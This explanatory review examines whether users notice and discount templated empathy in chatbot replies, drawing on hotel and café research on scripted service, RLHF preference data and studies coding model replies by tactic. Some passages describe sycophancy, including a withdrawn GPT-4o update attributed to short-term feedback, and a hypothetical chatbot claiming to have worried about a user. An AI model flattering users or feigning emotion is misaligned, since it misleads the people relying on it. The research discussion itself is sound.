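# Formulaic empathy from AI: whether users detect and discount it, and what that means for preference data

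## The question and the ideas it depends on

Formulaic empathy is supportive language that follows much the same pattern whatever the person or situation. Doctors, receptionists and call-centre staff have long used stock phrases. The issue matters more with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because many people now bring their problems to them and a single model can answer all of those people in the same way. People tend to like formulaic replies when they read them one at a time, and developers use their ratings and choices to train the next model. If people come to like the pattern less after seeing it often, ratings of single replies may not show it.

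Take an invented user, Marta. On Monday she tells a chatbot that her manager has given her project to a colleague. On Thursday she writes that a scan has found a shadow on her father's lung and that the family must wait ten days to learn more. On Sunday it is a quarrel with her sister over money, which has kept her up all night. The three replies run like this:

| Move | Monday: the project | Thursday: the scan | Sunday: the quarrel |
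|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | I'm so sorry, that sounds painful. | I'm so sorry you're facing this. | I'm sorry, that sounds exhausting. |
| Restating | You put months into this and then lost it in one meeting. | You have ten days to wait and no way to hurry them. | You said something you regret and can't stop replaying it. |
| Reassurance | Anyone would feel hurt. | It makes sense that your mind is racing. | It's natural to feel torn. |
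| Advice | You could ask your manager what lay behind the decision. | It might help to write down questions for the consultant. | You could send her a short message today. |
| Encouragement | You're more capable than this setback suggests. | You're stronger than you feel right now. | You clearly care about her, and that counts. |

Each of the three replies is fine on its own. The Thursday reply mentions the ten days, which a distracted friend might have missed, and its advice about the consultant is sensible. A stranger who saw only that reply would have no reason to mark it down. Marta has received all three, so she can see that the replies about her father's lung and her sister's money made the same five moves in the same order.

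A tactic is a single supportive move within a reply. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sort tactics into ten types. Marta's replies contain five of them: emotional expression, paraphrasing, validation, advice and empowerment. The other five are information, questioning, offers of assistance, self-disclosure and reappraisal (helping someone see a situation differently).

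A template is a recurring order of tactics, visible only by comparing many replies. The order can be fairly loose. In the scheme that Gueorguieva and colleagues use, the opening sympathy is optional, and paraphrasing and validation can swap places or alternate several times. They found one such template in most of the model replies they examined. Two replies can share a template without sharing a sentence, because the scheme records what each phrase does rather than how it is worded.

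They also warn against picturing an automated voicemail message, since a model's reply does refer back to what the person wrote. They compare the reply to a cliché instead. Readers may miss the cadence at first, they write, but it "will become noticeable after multiple interactions". They make this prediction in their discussion and did not test it.

### Detection, discount and the label penalty

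Detection means noticing that a reply follows a pattern. Marta has detected the pattern if she tells a friend on Sunday that the chatbot always begins by repeating her own words, even if she says so with some affection. This is different from noticing that an AI wrote the reply, which Marta already knew on Monday.

A discount is the lower value that a person gives a supportive reply because it seems formulaic. Marta discounts a reply if she reads that it makes sense for her mind to be racing, reflects that the chatbot would have said that anything she wrote made sense, and therefore takes less comfort from the line than she would have on Monday. Her opinion of the reply may fall just as far because the advice was poor or because she is in a worse mood on Sunday, but that would not be a discount.

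The label penalty is the fall in ratings when people learn that an AI wrote a reply, with the text unchanged. For example, strangers who are told that a chatbot wrote the Thursday reply might rate it lower than strangers who are told that a hospital volunteer wrote it. Each stranger sees only one reply, so repetition plays no part. Marta has known the author all along, so the label could lower her opinion of all three replies, but it does not readily explain a fall between Monday and Sunday. Evidence for a label penalty is therefore weak evidence about formulaic empathy, although people can describe both as users valuing empathy less when it comes from a machine.

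Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, could also produce a decline over the week. It can happen without the user forming any opinion about a pattern. The third "I'm sorry" may just affect the user less than the first. Habituation and discounting would look alike on a rating scale, so a researcher would need to find out what the user had noticed to tell them apart.

The same research covers two related chatbot traits, sycophancy and relationship-seeking, either of which can occur without formulaic empathy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm the user's views whether or not they merit it. A sycophantic reply on Sunday would have told Marta that her sister was entirely to blame. Relationship-seeking is behaviour that invites a social bond, such as simulated emotion, humour and self-disclosure. A chatbot would be doing this if it claimed to have been worrying about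 Marta since Thursday, and it could word the claim differently each time.

### What service work contributes

Employers required workers to show kindness long before chatbots existed. *The managed heart* (Hochschild, 2012; first published in 1983) introduced the term emotional labour for managing one's feelings for a wage to create a display that others can see. Hochschild's main case was the flight attendant. At a Delta Air Lines training centre, she heard a pilot tell trainees that their smile was their biggest asset and that they should go out and use it.

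A worker can meet that demand by surface acting, which is displaying an emotion without feeling it, or by deep acting, which is trying to feel the required emotion so that the display follows from it. A flight attendant who smiles at a rude passenger while angry at him is surface acting. If she persuades herself that he is probably afraid of flying, begins to feel sorry for him and then smiles, she is deep acting.

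Hochschild also considered the customers who receive the smile. She wrote that they "mentally subtract feeling with commercial purpose to it" and keep only what seems meant for them personally. They tell themselves that it is the worker's job to be friendly. Hochschild offered this early version of the discount as an observation about everyday life, and left later researchers to test how well customers can do it.

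Some employers go further and give workers a service script, which prescribes wording or steps for dealing with customers. *The Impact of Service Scripts on Customer Citizenship Behavior* (Nguyen, Groth and colleagues, 2014) gives examples from Starbucks and the Ritz-Carlton hotels. Starbucks required staff to greet a customer within thirty seconds, chat before taking the order, call the order out in a set form, then make eye contact and say "Have a nice day". The Ritz-Carlton had a checklist of twenty rules, under which staff said "my pleasure" instead of "no problem", but later dropped the checklist. Research on emotional labour has mostly examined which emotions workers show, while scripts also prescribe what workers say and do, and in what order.

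A chatbot's template resembles a service script more than it resembles surface or deep acting. Both the template and the script set an order of moves, and a customer can detect either from the words alone. A company designs its script and trains its staff to follow it, while models seem to have learned their template in training. Surface and deep acting depend on what the worker feels behind the display. As Gueorguieva and colleagues note, scholars have objected that an AI has no emotions and so cannot truly empathise, which would leave it no feeling to fake or summon. Evidence that customers see through a forced smile may therefore have little bearing on chatbot text, and evidence that they notice a script is more relevant.

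### How ratings become a training target

Preference data are human judgments of model replies that developers use to train or evaluate models. Most commonly, a person reads a conversation and picks the better of two possible next replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, describes the variants. In some, the person also rates how much better the chosen reply is, on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers often reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. Paid raters do much of this work. Ordinary users do some too, when an app asks which of two replies they prefer or when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single reply.

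The winning reply need not be good, since, as Lambert points out, it is only better than the alternative on the screen. If both candidate replies to Marta's Thursday message open with sympathy and go through the same five moves, the rater will choose based on something else, perhaps the quality of the advice.

Developers then use this preference data to train a reward model, which predicts how well people will like any reply the language model might write. The reward model is usually a language model itself, altered to output a single number instead of text. During training it scores both replies in a pair, and the training software adjusts it to raise the score of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. After many pairs, the scores predict which reply a rater would pick, though only the difference between two scores is meaningful.

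In the last step, the language model writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If raters had even a slight preference for replies that restate the user's problem before giving advice, this step can make the language model do this routinely.

Real training is more complicated. Some methods train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Developers also use judgments made by other AI systems, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is not public. Training also takes into account more than whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness and safety as well, and explains that the weight the company gives to each signal shapes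 the model's behaviour.

Most preference data consist of short-horizon ratings, which people give during or just after one reply or one conversation. Lambert notes that raters normally judge only the final reply in a conversation. They can read the earlier turns, but the setup does not show them previous conversations. OpenAI has blamed a short horizon for a related problem, flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a notice about an update it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Flattery and sameness are different problems, so this is only a parallel.

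### Four claims that can fail separately

The suspicion that training rewards a kind of empathy that users will tire of is really a chain of claims:

1. Model replies to people in distress follow a template.
2. Users notice the template as they meet it again.
3. Users who notice it value the replies less.
4. The loss grows with exposure, and preference data do not record it.

Researchers can check for a template by comparing texts, without involving any users. But what they find in replies to strangers' posts may not hold for someone like Marta. Gueorguieva and colleagues could not study the effects of a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations or of instructions to adopt a persona. They presume that a model might learn a regular user's preferences and adjust. If so, the people who return most often would see less of the template than single replies suggest.

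Users may not notice even a strong template. Marta was thinking about her father, and the part of the reply about him was new. She had no reason to compare Thursday's answer with Monday's, or to look for the patterns a researcher looks for when coding hundreds of replies by tactic.

Users who notice the template may not mind it. Some patients like a doctor who always asks the same questions in the same order, and Marta might find the chatbot's routine steadying for a similar reason. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people may even get used to this way of offering comfort and begin to expect it from one another as well as from machines.

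The claim about growth and missing data has two parts. Marta's opinion might drop once, in the second week, and then hold steady, which would show up in a trial only slightly longer than usual. A slow decline over many months would be much harder to see. As for the data, raters may already be familiar with the template. Someone who judges replies for a living may see it far more often than any user does, and Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences among the field's open questions. In data from everyday use, a thumbs-down from Marta in her sixth week does reflect her weariness, but it is attached to one reply and mixed in with clicks from people who are trying the chatbot for the first time. Unless the developer also tracks how long each person has been using the chatbot, her complaint will look like a complaint about that reply.

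## How customers detect and react to scripted emotion

Research on hotel guests and café customers is relevant to two of these claims, that people notice formulaic kindness and that they then value it less. Some of the studies look at faked feeling and others at scripted wording.

*Frontline Employees' Display of Fake Smiles and Angry Faces* (Lechner, Mathmann and Paul, 2022) cites estimates that employees fake their emotions in one to two thirds of all customer interactions. Despite this exposure, customers in ordinary transactions seem to be only a little better than chance at detecting faked emotion.

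### Telling a faked smile from a real one

Groth, Hennig-Thurau and Walsh (2009), in *Customer Reactions to Emotional Labor*, surveyed 285 pairs, each an employee and a customer they had just served. The employee reported how much surface acting and deep acting they had done during the transaction, and the customer estimated the same two things. Hochschild had supposed that customers mentally discount the commercial part of a smile. Comparing the employee's report with the customer's estimate shows whether customers can tell which smiles to discount.

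Customers mostly did not detect how much employees were acting. Their impressions correlated .20 with the employees' own reports for deep acting and .21 for surface acting, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. If one employee faked more than another, a correlation of .21 means that their customers would put the two in the right order about 57 times in 100, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve, compared with 50 times by guessing.

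The true correlation may be somewhat higher than .21, because employees can misjudge or misreport their own acting, and random error in either questionnaire pulls a correlation towards zero. But these errors would have to be very large for customers' detection to be anything close to reliable.

Groth and colleagues also scored each customer's detection accuracy by how closely the two questionnaires agreed. If an employee rates her own faking at six out of seven, an accurate customer also rates it at six. A customer who sees no faking in an employee who reports none is just as accurate. The score therefore does not measure suspicion, because a customer who assumes that everyone is faking will be accurate only about the employees who report faking.

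Accurately detecting faked emotion is also different from noticing a pattern. A customer can recognise a forced smile the first time she sees it, and she can notice that a receptionist says the same thing to every guest and still believe he means it.

People detect faked emotion better in the laboratory, where researchers can make the contrast with real emotion sharper. Lechner and Paul (2019), in *Is this smile for real?*, showed 304 students a film of about forty seconds in which a waitress greets a customer and takes a drinks order. The same actress played both versions, after fifteen hours of training over about six weeks. In one she used deep acting to make herself happy, and in the other she put herself in a neutral mood and moved only her face. Two coders catalogued the muscle movements in every smile. The genuine smiles raised her cheeks, which produces crow's feet around the eyes,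 while the faked ones were weaker and did not raise her cheeks.

On average, the students rated the genuine performance 4.3 out of 7 for sincerity and the faked one 3.5, a gap of about half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen viewer of the genuine film would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the faked one about 65% of the time. Even the genuine performance scored barely above the middle of the scale, though the waitress really was happy. Evidently some viewers doubted the real smile and others believed the fake one.

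The viewer's mood accounted for part of the error. Before the film, students wrote about an event that had made them happy, sad or bored. Those who wrote about a happy event found the waitress more sincere in both versions. Writing about a sad event had no matching effect. Lechner and Paul's explanation is that people tend to assume others are honest, and a good mood strengthens this tendency.

Thinking style also mattered. Students who relied heavily on both analysis and intuition gave higher sincerity ratings. Lechner and Paul had predicted this, arguing that such people notice more cues of every kind and that most cues in a friendly greeting are favourable. If they are right, paying more attention does not necessarily make a customer harder to fool.

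Earlier studies disagreed about whether people can recognise a genuine smile. Lechner and Paul list some that found people can, one that found a limited ability (the survey by Groth and colleagues) and others that found none. Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in test conditions more than from differences between people, since mood and the type of smile can greatly affect the results.

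### What a faked smile costs

Groth and colleagues also measured perceived customer orientation, which is how far customers felt that the employee was trying to meet their needs. Surface acting had no direct effect on this rating. It lowered the rating when customers accurately detected the acting (a path of −.16 in the statistical model), but not when the acting went unnoticed.

This is the pattern we would expect if customers discount scripted emotion only when they detect it. The effect is modest, though, and did not extend to customers' ratings of service quality. A customer may conclude that the clerk did not care much about her and still think he did the job well.

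The correlations in the same study look more dramatic, with customers who perceived more faking reporting less loyalty (−.24), while the faking that employees themselves reported had practically no relation to loyalty (−.01). Part of this gap may come from how the data were collected, so it doesn't establish that only the perception counts. Customers rated both the faking and their own loyalty in one questionnaire, while employees reported the actual faking. A customer who was pleased with the service for other reasons might rate the clerk as sincere and also report loyalty. In Lechner and Paul's experiment, a happy memory alone was enough to raise ratings of sincerity, which makes this explanation more plausible.

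The same caution applies to the −.16. If an employee reports a lot of faking and the customer is accurate, the customer also rated the employee as faking a lot. The finding about accurate customers is therefore partly another comparison of two answers from the same customer.

In an experiment, researchers can control whether a customer meets a sincere employee. For *Are All Smiles Created Equal?* (2006), Hennig-Thurau, Groth and colleagues put 223 consumers through a simulated service encounter with actors playing employees. The actors varied how much they smiled and, independently, whether they used surface or deep acting. The authenticity of the display affected how customers felt afterwards, but the amount of smiling did not, although the researchers had expected smiles to spread from employee to customer by simple contagion.

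Because the researchers set the employee's sincerity in advance, the customers' later feelings cannot explain it. But an actor who has talked herself into liking a customer may also listen better or speak more warmly, and any of these could improve the customer's mood. A change in mood also doesn't prove that customers had worked out who was faking. Lechner and Paul controlled the first problem more tightly, with a fixed script and a pretest in which viewers rated the waitress's competence about equally in both films.

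When customers spend their own money, the average effect of employees' sincerity seems to disappear. Lechner and Mathmann (2021), in *Bringing Service Interactions Into Focus*, matched 118 customers of a café in southern Germany with the staff who had served them. Staff rated how genuine their emotions had been, and customers recorded their bill and tip. Tips averaged 13 per cent and overall did not depend on whether the employee had been sincere. Lechner and colleagues also found no overall effect in 104 employee-customer pairs from a café in southern Germany. The two samples are so similar in staff numbers, customers' ages and how busy the café was reported to be that they may overlap, so it is safer not to count them as separate confirmations.

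Findings in the wider literature are also mixed. According to Lechner and colleagues, two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) found no general link between faked emotion and service performance. A third, by Hülsheger and Schewe in 2011, found associations that varied so much between samples that other factors must have influenced them. Yet Lechner and Paul cite that third meta-analysis as evidence that genuine displays are markedly better for customer satisfaction than faked ones.

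Both statements could be true if sincere warmth pleases customers on average while faked warmth does them no consistent harm. Some of the apparent penalty for faking would then be the absence of the benefit that sincere warmth brings. The difference between a missing benefit and actual harm matters to a business, since a café can go without the benefit for years and keep its customers.

### Which customers mind

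Customers may also differ in how they react, even when the average effect is zero. Lechner and Mathmann looked for such differences by distinguishing between two kinds of motivation. People with a prevention focus are mainly concerned with safety and avoiding bad outcomes, while those with a promotion focus are mainly concerned with gains and growth. In the café, sincerity affected tips only among the customers who leaned most towards prevention, who left less when the employee's display was less genuine.

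A questionnaire about motivation could reflect some other difference between customers, so Lechner and Mathmann also induced the motivation experimentally. In one experiment, participants wrote down either their duties and obligations or their hopes and goals. They then looked at photographs of a hotel receptionist checking them in with either a natural smile or a lopsided one, a common sign of faked happiness. The lopsided smile lowered satisfaction among people who had written about their duties and had almost no effect on those who had written about their hopes.

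The reason appears to be suspicion. In another experiment, a waitress recommended a grape juice. In her description, some participants read that the juice might help protect the heart, while others read about energy and a pleasant taste. When her smile was faked, satisfaction averaged 4.33 out of 7 with the health description and 5.57 with the other. Participants in a preventive frame of mind were more likely to see the faked smile as deceptive, and this inference accounted for their lower satisfaction. Customers seem to see the same forced smile as ordinary politeness or as a sales trick, depending on how guarded they are.

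Lechner and colleagues tested a more situational factor, customers' confidence that they had chosen the right business. In their café data, more faking went with lower tips among the least confident 23 per cent of customers, but with higher tips among the most confident 37 per cent. The researchers had expected confidence only to reduce the harm from faking.

This oddity did not recur in the hotel experiment that followed, in which 127 participants imagined planning a romantic weekend and picked a hotel from a list. Half of them had an easy choice because one hotel was better than the others in every respect. The rest had to make trade-offs, such as between a lower price and a better location. All of them then saw photographs of the check-in. The table shows average satisfaction out of 7 in this experiment and in Lechner and Mathmann's hotel experiment.

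| Experiment | Customers | Genuine smile | Faked smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues | Sure of their choice of hotel | 6.08 | 5.83 |
| Lechner and colleagues | Unsure of their choice | 6.11 | 5.11 |
| Lechner and Mathmann | Thinking of hopes and goals | 6.44 | 6.43 |
| Lechner and Mathmann | Thinking of duties | 6.71 | 5.86 |

In the first experiment, customers who were unsure marked the faked smile down by a full point. The quarter-point drop among those who were sure was too small to distinguish from chance. Lechner and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that people look for signs of whether they chose well after a hard choice, and a forced smile from the receptionist makes them wonder. A further experiment, about choosing a massage studio, supported this account. For people who had doubts about their choice, faking led to second thoughts, which led to regret, which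 lowered satisfaction.

Even customers who minded faked emotion did not necessarily want staff to show their real feelings. In a filmed bookshop scene, satisfaction averaged 3.95 with an assistant who exaggerated her friendliness and 2.05 with one who was openly angry. Being sure of their choice of shop made people react less negatively to the false friendliness, but it did not soften their reaction to the anger.

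All of these experiments used imagined visits, and the participants had nothing at stake. Still, in both the experiments and the café data, the discount appeared to depend on the customer's state of mind. If it does, the average reaction in any study will depend on how many wary or doubtful people are in the sample, which may be one reason the meta-analyses found so much variation.

### Scripted words in routine and customised service

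Two papers by Liana Victorino of the University of Victoria and her colleagues tested how customers respond to scripted wording. Both used videos of guests in a real hotel, either checking in at the front desk or asking the concierge for help, such as with finding a restaurant. Each encounter came in versions with heavy, moderate and relaxed scripting.

In the first paper, published in 2012, viewers could tell the levels of scripting apart in both the check-in and the concierge encounters. Don Wardell, one of the researchers, said in the University of Utah's *New Research Shows Consumers Are Savvy to Scripted Service Encounters* that viewers noticed even subtle differences.

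According to the Cornell Center for Hospitality Research's *Cornell Research Study Advises Judicious Application of Service Scripts* (2008), which announced an earlier report on the work, each respondent watched only one of the scenarios, so they had no second version to compare it with. Presumably they compared it with hotel staff they remembered. That gives some support to the idea that people can carry a sense of a formula from one encounter to the next.

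Individual guests may still be poor at detecting scripted emotion. When each person sees only one video, researchers compare average ratings between groups, and those averages can differ clearly even if many individuals misjudge what they see. A survey that asks how scripted an encounter was also directs attention to something a tired guest at a front desk might never consider.

In *Scripting the Service Encounter*, Victorino, Verma and Wardell (2013) studied whether scripting lowered the perceived quality of a service. They found that more scripting made no difference in standardised encounters, which run much the same way for every customer, but that the heavily scripted version received the lowest ratings in customised encounters, where the customer wants something particular.

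Kwortnik and Withiam (2013) give further details in *The Effects of Service Scripts on Customer Satisfaction*, an account for hotel managers. The study drew just under 500 responses. For the check-in, strict scripting scored slightly higher than the alternatives, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the concierge, strict scripting did significantly worse than moderate and relaxed scripting, which did not differ from each other. Viewers seem to have tolerated a fair amount of scripting and objected only when it became rigid. Kwortnik and Withiam describe the detection and quality results as coming from a single study, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.

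Viewers recognised the script at the front desk but did not mind it, so detection alone was not enough to produce a discount. Wardell argued that people expect a routine when they collect a room key, but that someone asking for a recommendation wants to feel that the concierge cares about the request and sees them as an individual. A person who confides a private trouble is surely closer to the guest asking the concierge, though the reaction may not carry over from a concierge to a machine.

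The lower ratings might, however, reflect poor advice as much as any feeling of being processed. A concierge who sticks to prepared lines may give a less useful answer, because the lines cannot take account of what a particular guest likes to eat. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a concierge who gave an equally good recommendation in both versions and changed only the wording around it.

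Groth and colleagues also examined whether the type of service altered customers' reactions, and they found no difference. However, they measured faked feeling, while Victorino and colleagues varied prepared wording. A rigid script can stop a concierge from answering a question in a way that a forced smile does not. Dividing 285 pairs among types of service also makes a difference harder to detect, particularly if the underlying effect is as small as −.16. The null result is therefore not a failed replication of the hotel study, but it does suggest that the contrast between routine and customised service may not apply to every kind of insincerity.

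Wording and feeling also affect each other. Victorino, Bolinger and Verma (2012), in *Service Scripting and Authenticity*, surveyed 2,407 customers of American hotels and restaurants. Almost half focused on how scripts led staff to treat them, and were generally negative. About a third focused on whether the job got done, and valued scripts for ensuring staff left nothing out. Respondents were uniformly negative about employees who were plainly going through the motions. They reacted well to employees who seemed to mean what they said, although only a minority reported encountering any.

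Respondents apparently assumed that scripts were everywhere. Kwortnik and Withiam report that respondents rated concierge service as less scripted than check-in, but still placed every hotel service above the midpoint of the scripting scale. They objected mainly to scripts delivered without conviction.

### Customers who come back

Almost all of this evidence comes from single encounters. Participants watched one film, looked at one set of photographs, or filled in a questionnaire after one transaction. Nobody recorded how the same customer responded to the same smile in later encounters.

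Chi and Chen (2019), in *Relationship matters*, similarly complained that research had concentrated on the immediate effects of emotional labour. They studied insurance, where customers have a continuing relationship with an agent, and collected data in two waves. They measured how much customers bought and whether they were willing to stay with the agent and recommend the agent to others. They also examined whether the strength of the relationship changed the effects of the agent's acting.

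A design like this is suited to testing whether an agent's insincerity has delayed negative effects, but less suited to testing whether a customer values the tenth warm phone call less than the first. For that, researchers would need to follow the same customers through many interactions and record what the agent did and how the customer reacted each time.

Customers in the café surveys reported an average of 29 visits, with a standard deviation of 68, so a few must have come very often. Lechner and Mathmann found that the number of visits did not predict the tip, and their result about prevention-focused customers held when they controlled for visits. That control accounts only for a general difference in how regulars tip, and does not show whether a faked smile lowers the tip more with a regular than with a newcomer. The researchers could test this by checking whether sincerity mattered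 more as visits increased, although 118 pairs would be enough to detect only a fairly large difference.

The survey of 2,407 hospitality customers better reflects repeated encounters with scripts, because it asked people about their own experience. Almost half were negative, whereas people who watched a video of a single scripted check-in were indifferent. This difference could mean that people tire of scripts with repeated exposure. It could just as easily arise because a general question about scripts brings the worst examples to mind, or because the survey covered all kinds of services and the video showed only a routine one.

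Any study of regulars would also have to track whether the employee's feelings change. A waitress who has served the same man for a year may have grown fond of him. If her smile is now sincere, his continued pleasure in it would be weak evidence of how people respond to repeated acting.

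## The template in model-written empathy

Researchers in the hotel experiments wrote a script and then asked whether guests noticed it. Chatbots aren't given a script, so researchers first have to establish that their replies follow one. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 replies from people, all to Reddit posts by people seeking support.

The researchers ran two studies. In Study 1, they had 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field write 290 replies to 101 posts about relationships, family, work, travel and mental health. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 answered the same posts. In Study 2, they gave 1,000 posts to later versions of the same models. For the human replies, they took the most upvoted Reddit comment of at least 100 words under each post.

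In Study 1, replies from models and people both contained five or six of the ten tactics on average, but the models repeatedly used the same ones. Every GPT-4 Turbo reply included paraphrasing, and at least nine in ten included advice, validation and information. People paraphrased and advised almost as often, but they varied more in what else they did. In about 17% of their replies, they mentioned something from their own lives, which no model reply did. The models also rarely asked questions.

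### From a reply to a string of letters

To study the order of tactics, coders marked the phrase that performed each one and gave it a letter. A sentence could contain more than one tactic, and neighbouring phrases with the same tactic counted once. By these rules, the chatbot's Thursday reply to Marta, about her father's scan, comes out like this:

| Phrase | Tactic | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry | Emotional expression | X |
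| you're facing this. You have ten days to wait and no way to hurry them. | Paraphrasing | P |
| It makes sense that | Validation | V |
| your mind is racing. | Paraphrasing | P |
| It might help to write down questions for the consultant. | Advice | A |
| You're stronger than you feel right now. | Empowerment | E |

The reply becomes the string XPVPAE. The template also uses I for information and R for reappraisal. It does not include the other three tactics (questioning, self-disclosure and assistance).

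The researchers described the template with a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search text. The pattern for the opening of a reply is `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`, which breaks down as follows:

- `^` means that the match must start at the beginning of the reply.
- `X?` allows one emotional expression or none.
- `[PV]+` requires at least one letter, and allows any number, as long as each is P or V.
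- `[XE]?` allows a single X or E, or neither.
- `[AIP]+` requires one or more letters from A, I and P.

In the Thursday reply, `X?` matches the X, `[PV]+` matches PVP, `[XE]?` matches nothing and `[AIP]+` matches the A. The final E is left over. The Monday and Sunday replies are both XVPVAE, a slightly different order that matches just as well. Suppose a friend had texted Marta, "Oh no. When do you see the consultant? The waiting was the worst part when my mum had hers." This does not match, because the opening X is followed by a question where the pattern needs a P or a V.

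Gueorguieva and colleagues judged each pattern by two measures. Coverage across replies is the percentage of a writer's replies that match the pattern. Coverage within a reply is the share of a reply's letters that the pattern accounts for, averaged over all matching replies. In Marta's case, the opening pattern accounts for five of the six letters, or 83%.

A short pattern matches many replies but covers only a small part of each. The researchers therefore extended the opening in four steps, adding `[VXER]+` and `[AIP]+` in turn until they reached `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`. Replies that end before this long pattern does still count if one of the shorter versions covers the whole reply. Marta's counts because the first extension matches the E left over from the opening.

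### How many replies fit

| Writer | Replies matching the opening (%) | Replies matching the full pattern (%) | Coverage within those replies, full pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: people | 61.0 | 40.3 | 81.7 |
| Study 1: GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Study 1: Llama 3.1 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| Study 1: Qwen2.5 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| Study 2: people | 11.7 | 6.4 | 90.3 |
| Study 2: GPT-4o | 71.9 | 68.9 | 87.7 |
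| Study 2: Llama 3.3 | 87.9 | 82.9 | 91.3 |
| Study 2: Qwen3 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 81.1 |

The full pattern matched 83 to 90% of model replies in Study 1, compared with 40% of human replies. In Study 2, it matched 60 to 83% of model replies and 6.4% of human replies.

In the full pattern, the brackets `[AIP]` and `[VXER]` alternate and together contain all seven of the pattern's letters. After the opening, a reply can therefore use those seven tactics in any order and still match. Only a question, a personal story or an offer of help can break the match. So the evidence for a fixed order comes mainly from the opening, where the writer restates or validates the problem and then moves on to advice, information or more restating. The rest of the pattern mostly shows which tactics the writer left out.

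The gap between models and people exists partly because people have experiences of their own to share. Some human replies don't match the template because the writer said "that happened to me too", which a model could say only by making something up. But the two groups also differ on the opening alone, by about 30 percentage points in Study 1 and at least 50 in Study 2.

Raters still found the models' replies more empathetic. Five hundred people recruited online scored the Study 1 replies for empathy on a five-point scale, without being told who had written each one. The three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 and the human writers 3.71, which is in line with pooled results from many similar comparisons.

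Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template is one reason for this preference. The ratings are consistent with that but do not test it, because the model and human replies being compared may differ in many other ways, such as fluency. A better test would use only the human replies and check whether the 40% that fit the pattern scored higher than the rest.

### How well the finding holds up

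The researchers developed the pattern by inspecting the Study 1 replies and running a search program on them, so it was bound to fit those replies well. Study 2 is the fairer test, and the fit was weaker there, especially for Qwen, which dropped from 90% to 60%.

The share of human replies that fit the template depends heavily on who wrote them. Of the Reddit comments, 68% mentioned the commenter's own life, which helps explain why so few fit. The psychology graduates are a better comparison, since the researchers asked them to write the most empathic reply they could. Some of them may have used AI, because the researchers excluded only the obvious cases. If so, the true human share in Study 1 is below 40%.

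The studies also compare each model, in effect one writer, with a group of people, 27 in Study 1 and probably hundreds in Study 2. Any one of those people may have a formula too. Most of the graduates wrote ten or more replies, so the data could be used to test whether individuals repeat themselves as much as models do, but the coverage figures pool all the human writers. For someone like Marta, who has several friends and one chatbot, the pooled comparison may be more realistic.

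The instructions also differed. The models had to act as a "peer supporter" and write between 100 and 150 words, while the graduates had no word limit. Length could matter because a longer reply has more room for a question or story that breaks the pattern. But GPT-4 Turbo exceeded its limit and averaged 234 words, the same as the graduates, and its replies still matched the template twice as often as theirs.

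Using a single prompt may also have made the replies more alike. The prompt closely follows one that Lee, Suh and colleagues used in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024). They had tried out twenty models beforehand, and mention in a footnote that "all model responses followed a similar template". So the similarity extends well beyond six models, but it may not hold under very different instructions.

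Coding errors are another concern. In Study 2, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the coding. Checked against the human coding of Study 1, it scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and it was least accurate on reappraisal, emotional expression and validation. Human coders also disagreed with one another. Turning one coder's string into another's took 3.7 edits on average, in strings of about 10.6 letters.

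Many of these errors do not affect whether a reply matches the pattern, because the tactics that are easiest to confuse often share a bracket. Mistaking validation for reappraisal late in a reply, for example, does not change the match. Mistakes in the opening matter more, and could either create a false match or hide a real one. The instructions to Claude stress splitting sentences such as "it's understandable that you're overwhelmed" into validation and paraphrasing, which makes the template's opening easier to find. But the human coders had found the same opening in Study 1, so the machine coding did not create it.

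### Conversations and newer models

All of these were single replies. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same ten tactics across whole conversations, using 322 emotional conversations between users and older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) and 50 with human supporters. When a model used a tactic in one turn, the chance of it using that tactic again in the next was between 0.50 and 0.56, compared with 0.27 for human supporters.

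Much of this difference probably comes from length. The human turns averaged about 21 words and two tactics. Small Qwen3 models replying in the same conversations wrote turns more than three times as long, with about four and a half tactics. If tactics were chosen at random from a set of ten, a tactic used in one turn would reappear in the next 20% of the time with two tactics per turn, and 45% of the time with four and a half.

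Zhan and colleagues also found that models were far more likely to use a tactic if they had used it in the previous turn, whereas for people the previous turn made little difference. Length explains this difference less well than it explains the first comparison. The difference may still partly reflect the users, since someone who asks for advice in every message will get advice in every reply.

Two other 2026 studies include more recent models. In *HEART*, Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had people and 16 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, write the next message in 300 support conversations. They report that the models' messages tended to follow "a consistent template", but this is an impression from reading the messages. They did not test the order of the parts within each message.

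Both people and models used some of the 15 support strategies much more often than others, but the difference was smaller for people. Their most common strategy appeared 60 percentage points more often than their least common, compared with 71 to 80 points for the model families. In 20 of the 300 conversations, the person seeking support was angry, sceptical or resistant to help. In those conversations, the models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere, while people more often acknowledged the tension or set a limit.

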